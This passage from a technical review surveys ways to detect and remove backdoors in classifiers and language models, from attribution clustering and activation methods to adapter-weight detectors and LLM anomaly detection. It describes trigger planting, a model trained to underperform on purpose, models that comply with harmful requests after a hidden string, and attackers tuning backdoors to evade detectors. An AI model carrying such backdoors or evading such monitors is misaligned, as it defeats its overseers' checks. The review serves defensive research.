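| Accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger, after removal | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger, after removal | 90.91% | 90.48% |

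The smaller cluster contained no clean records in either experiment, so flagging everything in it would raise no false alarms. It would miss 0.1% of the clustered poisoned records with one trigger feature and 12% with two. An analyst who notices the value 66 can search for every record that contains it, including the 430 missed ones. But deleting only the smaller cluster and retraining would leave those 430 in the data, and they might be enough to plant the backdoor again.

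The researchers removed the backdoor without retraining. They first identified the paths that the triggered cluster used more than 50 times. Along those paths, they set the weights from the trigger features into the first hidden layer to zero. As the table shows, the model then detected malicious traffic about as well with the trigger as without it, which is good evidence that the method found the features responsible.

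It is weaker evidence that attributions were necessary. The value 66 lies outside the normal range of 62 to 64, so listing the minimum and maximum of each column would have exposed it without any model. A more demanding test would use a rare combination of ordinary values, like the triggers Pleiter and colleagues built. The trigger was also overrepresented in the clustered records. In the first experiment, 7.7% of the 41,875 records in the two clusters had the trigger, compared with 1% of the whole dataset. The paper does not explain the difference, but a larger share of triggered records makes a dense cluster easier to find.

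Høyheim and colleagues planted the triggers and trained the models themselves. They did not test a model without a backdoor, so it is unknown how often the method would flag a clean model. False alarms are possible because a clean model's contributions may also form several clusters, and some feature will always differ most between them.

### Shared feature values in malware

With malware, the attacker usually can't choose the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a clean-label attack that several later defences were tested against. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The trigger is a combination of particular values in several features, and the attacker uses SHAP values to choose features that strongly influence the classifier.

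Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, use SHAP values to find the poisoned files. Their method, MDR, starts by dropping features that hardly vary and training a surrogate model, a classifier used only for screening. For each file $i$, it keeps the set $D_i$ of feature-value pairs that push the prediction strongly toward "benign". The similarity of two files is the number of pairs they share:

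$$\text{similarity}(D_i, D_j) = |D_i \cap D_j|$$

Poisoned files all share the trigger's values, so they should be unusually similar to one another. MDR builds a graph in which each file is a node and each link is weighted by the similarity between the two files it connects. The Louvain algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of files linked more strongly to each other than to the rest.

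Legitimate files also form communities, for example because they come from the same software maker. To distinguish these from poisoned files, MDR takes the pairs that hold each community together and writes them into the feature lists of known malware. It then flags as suspicious the community whose pairs lower the malware score the most. This step directly tests whether the shared values can override evidence of malware, so the attributions are needed only to find candidates.

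The suspicious community may still include clean files, and some of its shared pairs may be harmless. MDR therefore generates combinations of the pairs and gives each combination $t$ a score:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ in the suspicious community}}{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ elsewhere}}$$

Suppose the community has 800 files, of which 600 are poisoned. A pair that occurs in all 800 and in 40,000 other files scores 0.02. The full trigger, which occurs in 600 files in the community and 3 outside it, scores 200. MDR treats the highest-scoring combination as the trigger and deletes every file that contains it. Here it would delete the 600 poisoned files in the community and the 3 outside it, and keep the community's 200 clean files.

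According to the abstract of *Make Data Reliable*, MDR removed more than 99.0% of poisoned files with a false positive rate below 0.1%, across different attack conditions and two datasets. The datasets were EMBER, which describes Windows programs, and Contagio, a collection of PDF files. In a training set of 600,000 files with 1% poisoned, those rates would leave fewer than 60 poisoned files and delete fewer than 600 clean ones. The low false positive rate is plausible because few clean files should match an exact combination of several values.

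Both figures come from datasets that the researchers had poisoned. One community will lower the malware score more than the others even in clean data, so anyone screening a dataset also needs to know what MDR deletes when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues considered this case, and the code published with the paper includes a run on unpoisoned EMBER data.

The method relies on every poisoned file having the same trigger values. Both the similarity measure and the final search depend on exact matches, which an attacker could reduce by varying the values slightly from file to file. The surrogate also has to learn the backdoor, or SHAP values will not reveal the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested different surrogates and final classifiers and concluded that MDR does not depend on a particular model.

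In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) use a different signal to defend against the same attack. Adding noise to the features affects poisoned samples more than clean ones. Their method raised accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%. They also found that triggered malware often evaded a classifier trained on clean data. The trigger's feature values already pushed that classifier toward "benign", so a large attribution on them would not prove that anyone had poisoned the training set.

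In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi, Boboila and colleagues cluster the training data and train a first model on the largest cluster. They then use the model's loss on each remaining cluster, a measure of its prediction error, to decide which ones contain poison. *PBP* (2024) instead repairs the malware classifier after training.

More recent work on the attack suggests that results for one choice of trigger values may not carry over to others. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger features fixed and varied only how the attacker picks their values. On EMBER, an isolation forest caught 99.7% of poisoned files under one rule and 6.3% under another, although both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. It caught none when the attacker chose values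 that already occur together in benign files. Utomo and colleagues did not test MDR, but in one of the two attacks that Wang and colleagues used, the attacker also chooses values in combination. MDR therefore achieved its high removal rate on at least one kind of attack that is hard to detect from raw feature values.

### Trigger words in text

In text, the features are words, and a trigger may be a rare word or a fixed sentence. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced AttDef, an early defence that treats words with large attributions as possible triggers. They tested it on BERT, a small language model by current standards, trained to classify film reviews, news articles and social media posts. The attacker inserted trigger words or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" into 15% of the training texts from one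 class and changed their labels.

AttDef first sets aside texts that look unmodified, using a separate language model trained to recognize replaced words. It then calculates word attributions for the remaining texts by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the words. For each label, AttDef counts how often each word's attribution exceeds a threshold, and it lists the word as a suspected trigger if the count is at least 0.5% of the number of training texts.

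This count is an importance statistic that depends on the poisoning rate just as a high percentile does. A trigger in fewer than 0.5% of the texts can't reach the minimum, however large its attributions. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a far smaller share of poisoned texts.

Even at a poisoning rate of 15%, the list was inaccurate. On average, it included 65% of the trigger words, but only 16% of the words on it were triggers. An earlier method, BFClass, found 47% of the triggers, and 44% of the words it listed were triggers.

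AttDef masks words in each new text instead of deleting training texts. It masks every word on the list and any word with a large attribution in that text, then gives the result to the backdoored model. This reduced the attack success rate by 80 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for BFClass. Much of that improvement may come from checking attributions in the new text. In one test on IMDB film reviews, the list contained none of the real triggers, but the full defence reduced the success rate by 91 points.

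Masking also removes useful words. Li and colleagues chose the lowest attribution threshold that reduced accuracy by at most 2% on a small clean validation set. On models without a backdoor, the defence reduced test accuracy by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across datasets. They also found that several triggers in the same text were harder to remove than one. When they used AttDef only on incoming social media posts, it reduced the attack success rate by 61 points with one trigger word per post, but by only 24 points with three. They suggest that the trigger words share the attribution, as in the loan model with a divided trigger.

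*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gets much better results at picking out trigger words, but for a different task. It explains the decisions of an ensemble that classifies many partly masked copies of a text and takes a majority vote. The experiments used 1,000 copies, each keeping a random 20% of the words. Masking makes attacks harder because most copies leave out any particular trigger word.

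For a text of $d$ words, the importance of word $i$ for the winning label $\hat{y}$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\bigl(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid x_i \in z\bigr)$$

where $z$ is a random set of kept words and $h(z)$ is the label the underlying model gives it. In practice, the program takes all the copies that include the word and calculates the share that voted for the winning label. If 90% of the copies with one word and 55% of the copies with another did so, the first gets the higher score. The votes already exist, so the explanation adds almost no computing time. Applying ordinary Shapley values to the ensemble could require about a million predictions per text, with 1,000 altered versions of the text and 1,000 masked copies of each.

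Wang and Jia tested the method on texts whose trigger words had caused the ensemble to give the wrong answer. On IMDB reviews, the five highest-scoring words included 89.2% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. About 54% of the five reported words were triggers. The highest possible share was about 60%, because these figures imply about three trigger words per review.

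The comparison with Shapley values is imperfect because Wang and Jia applied them only to the underlying model, to limit computation, while their own method explained the ensemble's vote. A word that matters to the model when it is given the full text may matter less in the vote. The experiment also measured only whether the method could find the trigger in a text known to contain one. The method returns five words for every text, including clean ones, so the recall of 0.892 is not a detection rate for poisoned training examples.

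The ensemble makes it hard for an attacker to hide the trigger from the explanation. Changing a few words can alter only the votes of copies that include at least one of them. To change the outcome, the attacker has to change enough of those votes, which also raises the altered words' scores. Wang and Jia use this to prove that if the attacker changes no more than a given number of words, at least a certain number of the altered words must appear among the highest-scoring ones. This minimum depends on the text and falls as the attacker changes more words.

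For language models that generate text, a screener can also trace a bad response to the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests this on models fine-tuned with 5,000 instructions, of which 5% began with the trigger "TY" and had responses with altered sentiment. Given a prompt that activated the backdoor, the method ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones almost perfectly. It attributes the response to whole examples, so someone still has to read them to find the trigger. It also requires a prompt that activates the backdoor, which usually means someone has already noticed the problem.

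### Clustering internal representations

Two older methods examine a network's internal representation of each input, which is the set of values that the units in a late layer produce. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from much the same idea as the attribution methods. A network may label both a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed limit sign as "speed limit", but for different reasons, and the activations of the last hidden layer should reflect the difference.

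The researchers train a network on the suspect data. For each label, they reduce the examples' activations to ten dimensions and divide them into two clusters with *k*-means. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones. Clustering the raw images of digits instead was largely unsuccessful.

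The algorithm always produces two clusters, even for clean data, so the screener needs a further test. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters' sizes, because clean classes in their experiments split roughly in half while poisoned ones split unevenly. They also suggest measuring how well two clusters fit the data. Their most thorough test is to retrain the network without one cluster and classify the removed examples with the new network. If most of them get a different label from their own, the cluster is probably poisoned. This works for mislabelled examples, but a clean-label attack would probably pass, because its poisoned files belong to the class on their label.

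Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a continuous score. For the examples with a given label, let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $i$ and $\bar{R}$ the average. They find the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most and calculate

$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

Poisoned examples should get high scores if the trigger accounts for much of the variation. In one experiment, adding plane images with a trigger to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. As with activation clustering, the method did not work on the raw images.

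Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that the group means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula requires the means to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24 when 1% are. The method may work with less separation, but the requirement grows as the poisoned fraction shrinks because of the same dilution that affects the variance of attributions.

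The screener also has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the screener doesn't know which class the attacker targeted. The CIFAR-10 image dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images, so a limit of 250 means deleting 3,750 images. At least 3,500 of them would be clean, a false alarm rate of about 7%. That may be acceptable when the aim is to retrain a safe model, but it makes the scores poor evidence that any particular image is poisoned.

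Neither method identifies the feature responsible. With images this may not matter much, since a person who looks through the flagged road signs will see the stickers. In a table with 121 columns, the shared feature is harder to spot. A screener could compare every column between the two clusters, but would also find differences that have nothing to do with the prediction. Feature contributions restrict the search to columns the model uses. Once the screener knows the trigger, they can search the whole table for it and find poisoned rows that the clustering missed.

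Representation methods still have the stronger experimental record on images. *SCR* (2026) reconstructs each example's representation from a set of clean reference images and looks for differences that many examples share. Across twelve attacks, it found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average, with false alarm rates below 2% on each of three datasets. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two older methods and includes tests on unpoisoned data. Activation clustering flagged none of 4,708 clean chest X-rays in any of five runs, but on clean CIFAR-10 images the two methods agreed on false alarms in two of five runs. The study does not explain the difference.

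## Checking a finished model and the inputs it receives

A company that downloads a trained image classifier usually doesn't get the training data, and attributions for its own clean images may show no sign of a backdoor. It can instead construct inputs that might provoke the suspected behaviour and compute attributions for those. It can also collect many models known to be clean or backdoored, learn how their attributions differ, and see which group the suspect model resembles. Early work on images combined the two methods.

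### Provoking a backdoor with artificial images

Activation maximization changes an image step by step until a network gives a chosen class the highest probability it can. Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, in *TrojanInterpret*, write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2\right)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of class $c$ and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. If the network has learned a shortcut to that class, the search might come across part of the trigger. But the search follows gradients, and a backdoor like the nonlinear unit in the earlier loan example has none to follow at clean values.

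Pilipenko and colleagues therefore also add triggers of their own. They start with clean images and make two more versions of each, one that activates a backdoored network as strongly as possible and one as little as possible. They then put random triggers on all the images. These triggers are of the same two types as the attacker's, either a small patch or a faint noise pattern blended into the whole image, but they are not the ones the attacker used.

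Every network under test receives the same images. For each image, the program computes a saliency map, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. It then makes histograms of the saliency values, including separate ones for the values above high quantiles. A second classifier, trained on the histograms of networks known to be clean or backdoored, predicts whether the tested network has a backdoor.

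The networks came from a 2022 competition, which supplied 1,000 each for training, validation and testing. They covered four image datasets, and half had backdoors, divided equally between the two trigger types. On average, the method distinguished networks with blended triggers from clean ones with 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84. With patch triggers, accuracy was 62% and the AUC was 0.57. The AUC (or AUROC) is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

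The two figures for blended triggers are hard to reconcile. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, a classifier that is right 96% of the time must have an AUC of at least 0.92. With twice as many clean networks as backdoored ones, the minimum is 0.88. The paper's conclusion also gives an accuracy of 97.4%, which doesn't match the paper's average. Separate rates of false alarms and missed detections might have resolved this, but the paper doesn't report them.

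The difference between trigger types is more credible because both measures show it clearly. Pilipenko and colleagues attribute it to trigger size. A patch affects a small part of the image, while blended noise affects all of it. A histogram over all pixels can therefore hide a patch, much as an average over all rows of a table hides a rare trigger.

### Attributions toward a class the network did not choose

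*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) uses only clean images but computes counterfactual attributions for them. An ordinary attribution for a stop sign explains why the network answered "stop", while a counterfactual attribution measures how much each part of the network contributed to the score of a class the network did not choose, such as "speed limit".

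They calculate it for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer and average over a set of clean images $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\alpha_k^z(\mathcal{X}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x_i \in \mathcal{X}} \text{Attr}(f(x_i),\, c_k,\, z)$$

Here $z$ is a neuron, $c_k$ is the losing class, and Attr is an attribution method such as gradient times activation. The result is an importance statistic for neurons instead of input features.

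The method depends on backdoor neurons also responding to clean images, because a neuron that responded only to the trigger would be inactive on those images and get no attribution. In a backdoored network, Sikka and colleagues found that, for the target class, the neurons with large attributions on triggered images also had large ones on clean images. One of these neurons responded both to the trigger and to ordinary parts of the picture. They also argue mathematically that if an attacker trains a trigger to work despite small changes, its effect will be concentrated in a few neurons.

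A clean network also has neurons that favour each class, so a large attribution is not enough to identify a backdoor. The method next sets each of the highest-ranked neurons to twice the largest activation in the layer and measures how quickly the network's accuracy on clean images falls. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 5 toward "speed limit" and outputs 0.2 on an ordinary stop sign. It contributes 1 to the "speed limit" score, which is not enough to change the answer. If the largest activation in the layer is 3, the neuron is set to 6 and contributes 30, and the network may well call every image a speed limit sign.

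In a backdoored network, accuracy should collapse after the program has raised only a few neurons, while in a clean one it should fall more gradually. The screener doesn't know the target class, so the program repeats the test for every class. The accuracy curves then go to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored networks. This classifier doesn't depend on the number or order of the classes, so it can check networks built for different tasks.

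The table shows the mean AUC on four collections of networks, half of them backdoored. The last three come from TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, and Cassandra looks for a single small change that alters the network's answer on many images.

| Collection | Networks | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
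|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Cassandra did about as well as Sikka and colleagues' method on every collection except round 2, although they claim consistent gains of 10% over earlier methods. Each figure is an average over five random splits, with about 80 to 110 networks in each test set, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

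An AUC also gives no error rate for any particular threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks followed normal distributions with the same spread, a screener with an AUC of 0.95 would miss about a quarter of the backdoored networks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and one with an AUC of 0.75 would miss about three quarters.

How well the method detected backdoors in the round 2 networks depended on choices an attacker could control. The AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on images of every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes, and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when it worked on only one. An attacker who wants to make a network mistake stop signs for speed limit signs needs the trigger to work on only one class. Coloured polygons were easier to detect (0.83) than photographic filters applied to the whole image (0.65), the opposite of what Pilipenko and colleagues found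 for localized and image-wide triggers. The two methods summarize different things, so a trigger's size doesn't determine in general how easy it is to detect.

Detection was also better at higher poisoning rates, with an AUC of 0.78 for networks with a rate of 0.29 or more and 0.62 for the rest. A rate of 0.29 is far higher than many attacks require.

### Classifying weights instead of attributions

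A screener who has no examples of the trigger can also examine the model's weights, which requires no inputs. In the linear loan model, anyone can look at the weights and see the 8 on the referral code. A model with billions of weights has too many to read individually, but a classifier can learn which statistics of the weights tend to differ between clean and backdoored models.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, do this for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a large language model to a task. In the common LoRA type, the adapter changes a weight matrix by adding

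$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. Z-PEFT divides this change among the model's attention heads, the units that combine information from different positions in a text. For each head, it calculates the singular values of the change, which measure how strongly the change acts along each of several independent directions.

Sixteen numbers then summarize each head's singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. One of these numbers is the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which estimates how many directions matter. Singular values of 3, 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 3, while 6, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. Pitzalis and colleagues expect a backdoor to make concentrated changes because it must override the model's normal behaviour with a few influential examples. They feed the summaries to logistic regression, a linear classifier.

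The detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 on PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters, when the attacks and adapter settings in the test also appeared in training. When it was trained on three attacks on a news classification task and tested on a fourth, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 depending on which attack was held out, and averaged 0.94. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that uses the raw weights, averaged 0.84, although it completed fewer than three passes through the data in the 24 hours allowed for training. A third method, which uses five statistics from a single layer, averaged 0.47.

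The detector performed unevenly on unfamiliar adapters. When it was trained on a wide mixture of settings that left out one attack on instruction-following data, its AUROC on that attack was only 0.635. When the training data left out AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of the weight change during training, the AUROC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.263, which means the detector mostly scored clean adapters higher than backdoored ones. A screener can't tell from the score alone that the ranking is reversed for a given adapter type.

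The published accuracies are also higher than a screener should expect, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real screener wouldn't know. They did not test the method against attackers who imitate the statistics of clean adapters.

Z-PEFT uses SHAP values to explain its detector, not the suspect model. Each of the detector's features is a statistic such as the stable rank of one attention head, and its output is the log-odds that the adapter has a backdoor. The SHAP values showed that the detector relied on different statistics for different attacks, and that no single layer or head dominated. This may help the detector's developers judge whether it will work on new attacks, but it doesn't identify the word or phrase that activates the backdoor.

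### Attribution patching in language models

A screener can also check each prompt as it reaches a language model. A trigger's effects on the network should be visible at that point, but the screener has to distinguish them from the effects of other differences between prompts.

Attribution patching measures how much each internal component affects an answer. The direct way to find out is to replace the component's activation with another value, such as its average, run the rest of the network again and see how the output changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

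$$\text{effect of replacing } a_h \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

Here $a_h$ is the activation of attention head $h$, $\bar{a}_h$ is its average, and $m$ is the output of interest, for example the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". One forward and one backward pass give estimates for all the heads. For a linear model the formula is exact and, apart from its sign, equals the SHAP value of a feature, since both multiply a weight by a deviation from the average.

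EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether these estimates could reveal unusual prompts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the experiments in full. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about topics including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of reviews. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice, but to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned Bob. Bob's name therefore works like a trigger, except that it changes the rule the model follows instead of always producing the same answer.

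In an earlier version of the data, Alice and Bob were the only names. A detector could then do well by noticing that a prompt contained a new name, regardless of how the model responded to it. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names like Alice, which called for correct answers, and 16 like Bob, which called for the faulty rule. The trusted set, which served as reference data, contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Clean test prompts therefore also differed from the trusted set, and a good detector had to ignore that difference. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on many.

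For each prompt, they recorded either the activations or the effects estimated by attribution patching. They also tried a third set of features, called probe shift. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations. Probe shift estimates how much the probe's accuracy would fall if activations elsewhere in the network changed.

A scoring rule then measured how far each prompt was from the trusted set. One was the Mahalanobis distance,

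$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)}$$

where $v$ is the prompt's list of features, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted examples. The covariance takes account of features that normally rise and fall together. If one is high and the other low, the distance is large even when each value is ordinary on its own. Another rule, the local outlier factor, compares how closely other examples surround a prompt with how closely they surround its nearest neighbours.

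Both rules can score a prompt as soon as it arrives. A third rule, quantum entropy, also uses the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted prompts do, so it is better suited to reviewing past prompts than to blocking new ones. The table shows the mean AUROC across tasks. A high value means that Bob-like prompts tended to score higher than Alice-like ones.

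| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
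| Activations | Quantum entropy, whole batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Attribution patching did about as well as plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. EleutherAI had already concluded from its first round of tests that no attribution method consistently beat methods that use only activations. Access to the whole batch improved detection more than any choice of features did.

On Mistral, attribution patching with the local outlier factor detected Bob-like prompts about equally well whether or not Bob's faulty rule changed the answer. Johnston and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.844 for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.840 for those on which they differ. Attributions measure effects on the output, so they might be expected to work better when the rule changes the answer. The detector seems to have identified which mode the model was in rather than whether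 the answer was wrong.

Attribution patching picked up some information that activations missed. Scores from different activation detectors had a correlation of about 0.97 across tasks and layers, while the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was 0.60. In some cases, activations did no better than chance while attributions did slightly better. On the sentiment task with Llama, EleutherAI found that attribution methods, especially probe shift, did substantially better. But simply joining the two sets of features did not improve the average result.

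### Why the results were weaker on Llama

The averages combine very different results across tasks. For Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each of the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on each of the five non-arithmetic tasks. For Mistral, the range on the same non-arithmetic tasks was 0.49 to 0.91.

Some of Llama's low scores come from tasks where there was nothing to detect. On three tasks (natural language inference, science questions and the hemispheres of cities), the model never learned to behave differently for Bob. The published results for individual tasks still include these three, and Llama's overall averages probably do too. Llama did learn the faulty rule on population and sentiment, but the best detector still reached an AUROC of only 0.58 and 0.74, respectively.

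EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. The published Llama results support this on only two tasks. Mistral provides some more evidence, since the average detector was no better than chance on sentiment even though the model had clearly learned the faulty rule. The conclusion holds because two tasks are enough to show that reliable detection isn't guaranteed, but they give little indication of how often detection would fail.

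How strongly a model had learned to distinguish Alice from Bob explained part of the variation on Llama but little of it on Mistral. A better predictor was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were inside the network:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

$S$ is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. $S$ helps explain the failures, but a screener can't use it to predict them because calculating it requires knowing which prompts are Bob-like.

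EleutherAI also tried more elaborate descriptions of the activations, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. These did about as well as the raw activations. After the Llama results, the group gave the work a lower priority.

### Training a reference model to imitate the suspect

The EleutherAI detectors compare a prompt with other prompts in the same model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead compare two models on the same prompt. They fine-tune a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

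The method then gives both models a new prompt and adds up the differences between their activations $h_\ell$ over the layers $\ell$:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \bigl(1 - \cos(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x))\bigr)$$

The score should be near zero for ordinary prompts and high when the suspect model does something the reference model never learned. The method is meant to help a screener who doesn't know the trigger find prompts worth examining, and it computes no attributions.

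This is useful because inputs that nearly match the trigger can also produce a high score, since a backdoor with a precise condition has to recognize them too. In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with quotations from Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects and expressed each group's score as the number of standard deviations above the benign average. Prompts with the trigger scored 204. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, although neither activated the backdoor.

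The paper treats 1.645 as the threshold for a notable score because only 5% of values from a standard normal distribution exceed it. With 518 groups, about 26 would exceed that threshold by chance. One or two would exceed 2.74 by chance, so the score for fictional franchises is weak evidence on its own. The score for Harry Potter is much too high to be chance if the scores are close to normal.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. In every model, prompts containing the trigger scored well above near-miss prompts. They also measured how well the method's ranking placed relevant groups in its top ten, where 1 is perfect and a random order averages about 0.02 or less. Scores for the eight models ranged from 0.30 to 0.74. The method also ranked multiple-choice questions very high for a model trained to underperform on them.

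The paper doesn't report precision or recall for its detector, and it leaves the decision to a person who reads the highest-ranked prompts. As a control, the researchers checked whether the groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked high for other suspect models, and they mostly did not. This is good evidence that the rankings reflect each model's own behaviour, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate for clean models, because the other suspects also had hidden behaviours.

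The prompts were also favourable to the method. A language model wrote most of them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers because they expect any large collection to contain such prompts. They acknowledge that a large general collection would be a cleaner test. When the Harry Potter model instead generated 512 texts from scratch, only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. The method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

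A collection of ordinary prompts is unlikely to contain anything close to an arbitrary trigger. Two of the models complied with harmful requests whenever a prompt ended with a memorized string of characters. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top for both models, which suggested something unusual about how they handled refusals but did not reveal the string.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty when they trained the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every triggered prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a moderate penalty on both near-miss and ordinary prompts, it responded to 48% of triggered prompts and the group fell to 31st. With a stronger penalty, it responded to 13% and the group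 fell to 86th. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But a backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try several prompts, and a screener who read only the top 20 groups would miss it.

The results also depend on the choice of anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined two backdoored Qwen models with an anchor from the Llama family, the scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the score for the top ten places in the ranking fell from over 0.5 to 0.13 or less. Two independently trained models can also differ for harmless reasons, particularly in what they refuse to answer, and the researchers have no formal way to separate such differences from tampering.

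## Measuring false alarms and missed detections

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues observed in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that researchers had tested almost all backdoor defences only on backdoored models and had not reported how often they flag clean ones. The two network-traffic experiments by Høyheim and colleagues have the same gap. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score in such a test.

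When a detector finds nothing in a table from an unknown source, researchers can't tell whether the table is clean or the detector missed the poison. They therefore plant signals themselves, so that they know which rows they changed, which feature carries the trigger and which models were trained without it. However, the measured error rates apply only to signals like the planted ones. A detector that reliably finds a bright square in the corner of an image may still miss a rare combination of ordinary values in a table.

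### Designing the experiment

To test how well an importance statistic exposes backdoors in loan models, a team can train the models in pairs, with the same architecture, settings, random seed and clean rows, and add poisoned rows to only one model in each pair. Any systematic difference in attributions then comes from the poison. The team should repeat this with several seeds and several samples of rows, because two clean models trained from different random starts also have somewhat different attributions. A useful statistic has to change more under poisoning than between clean models.

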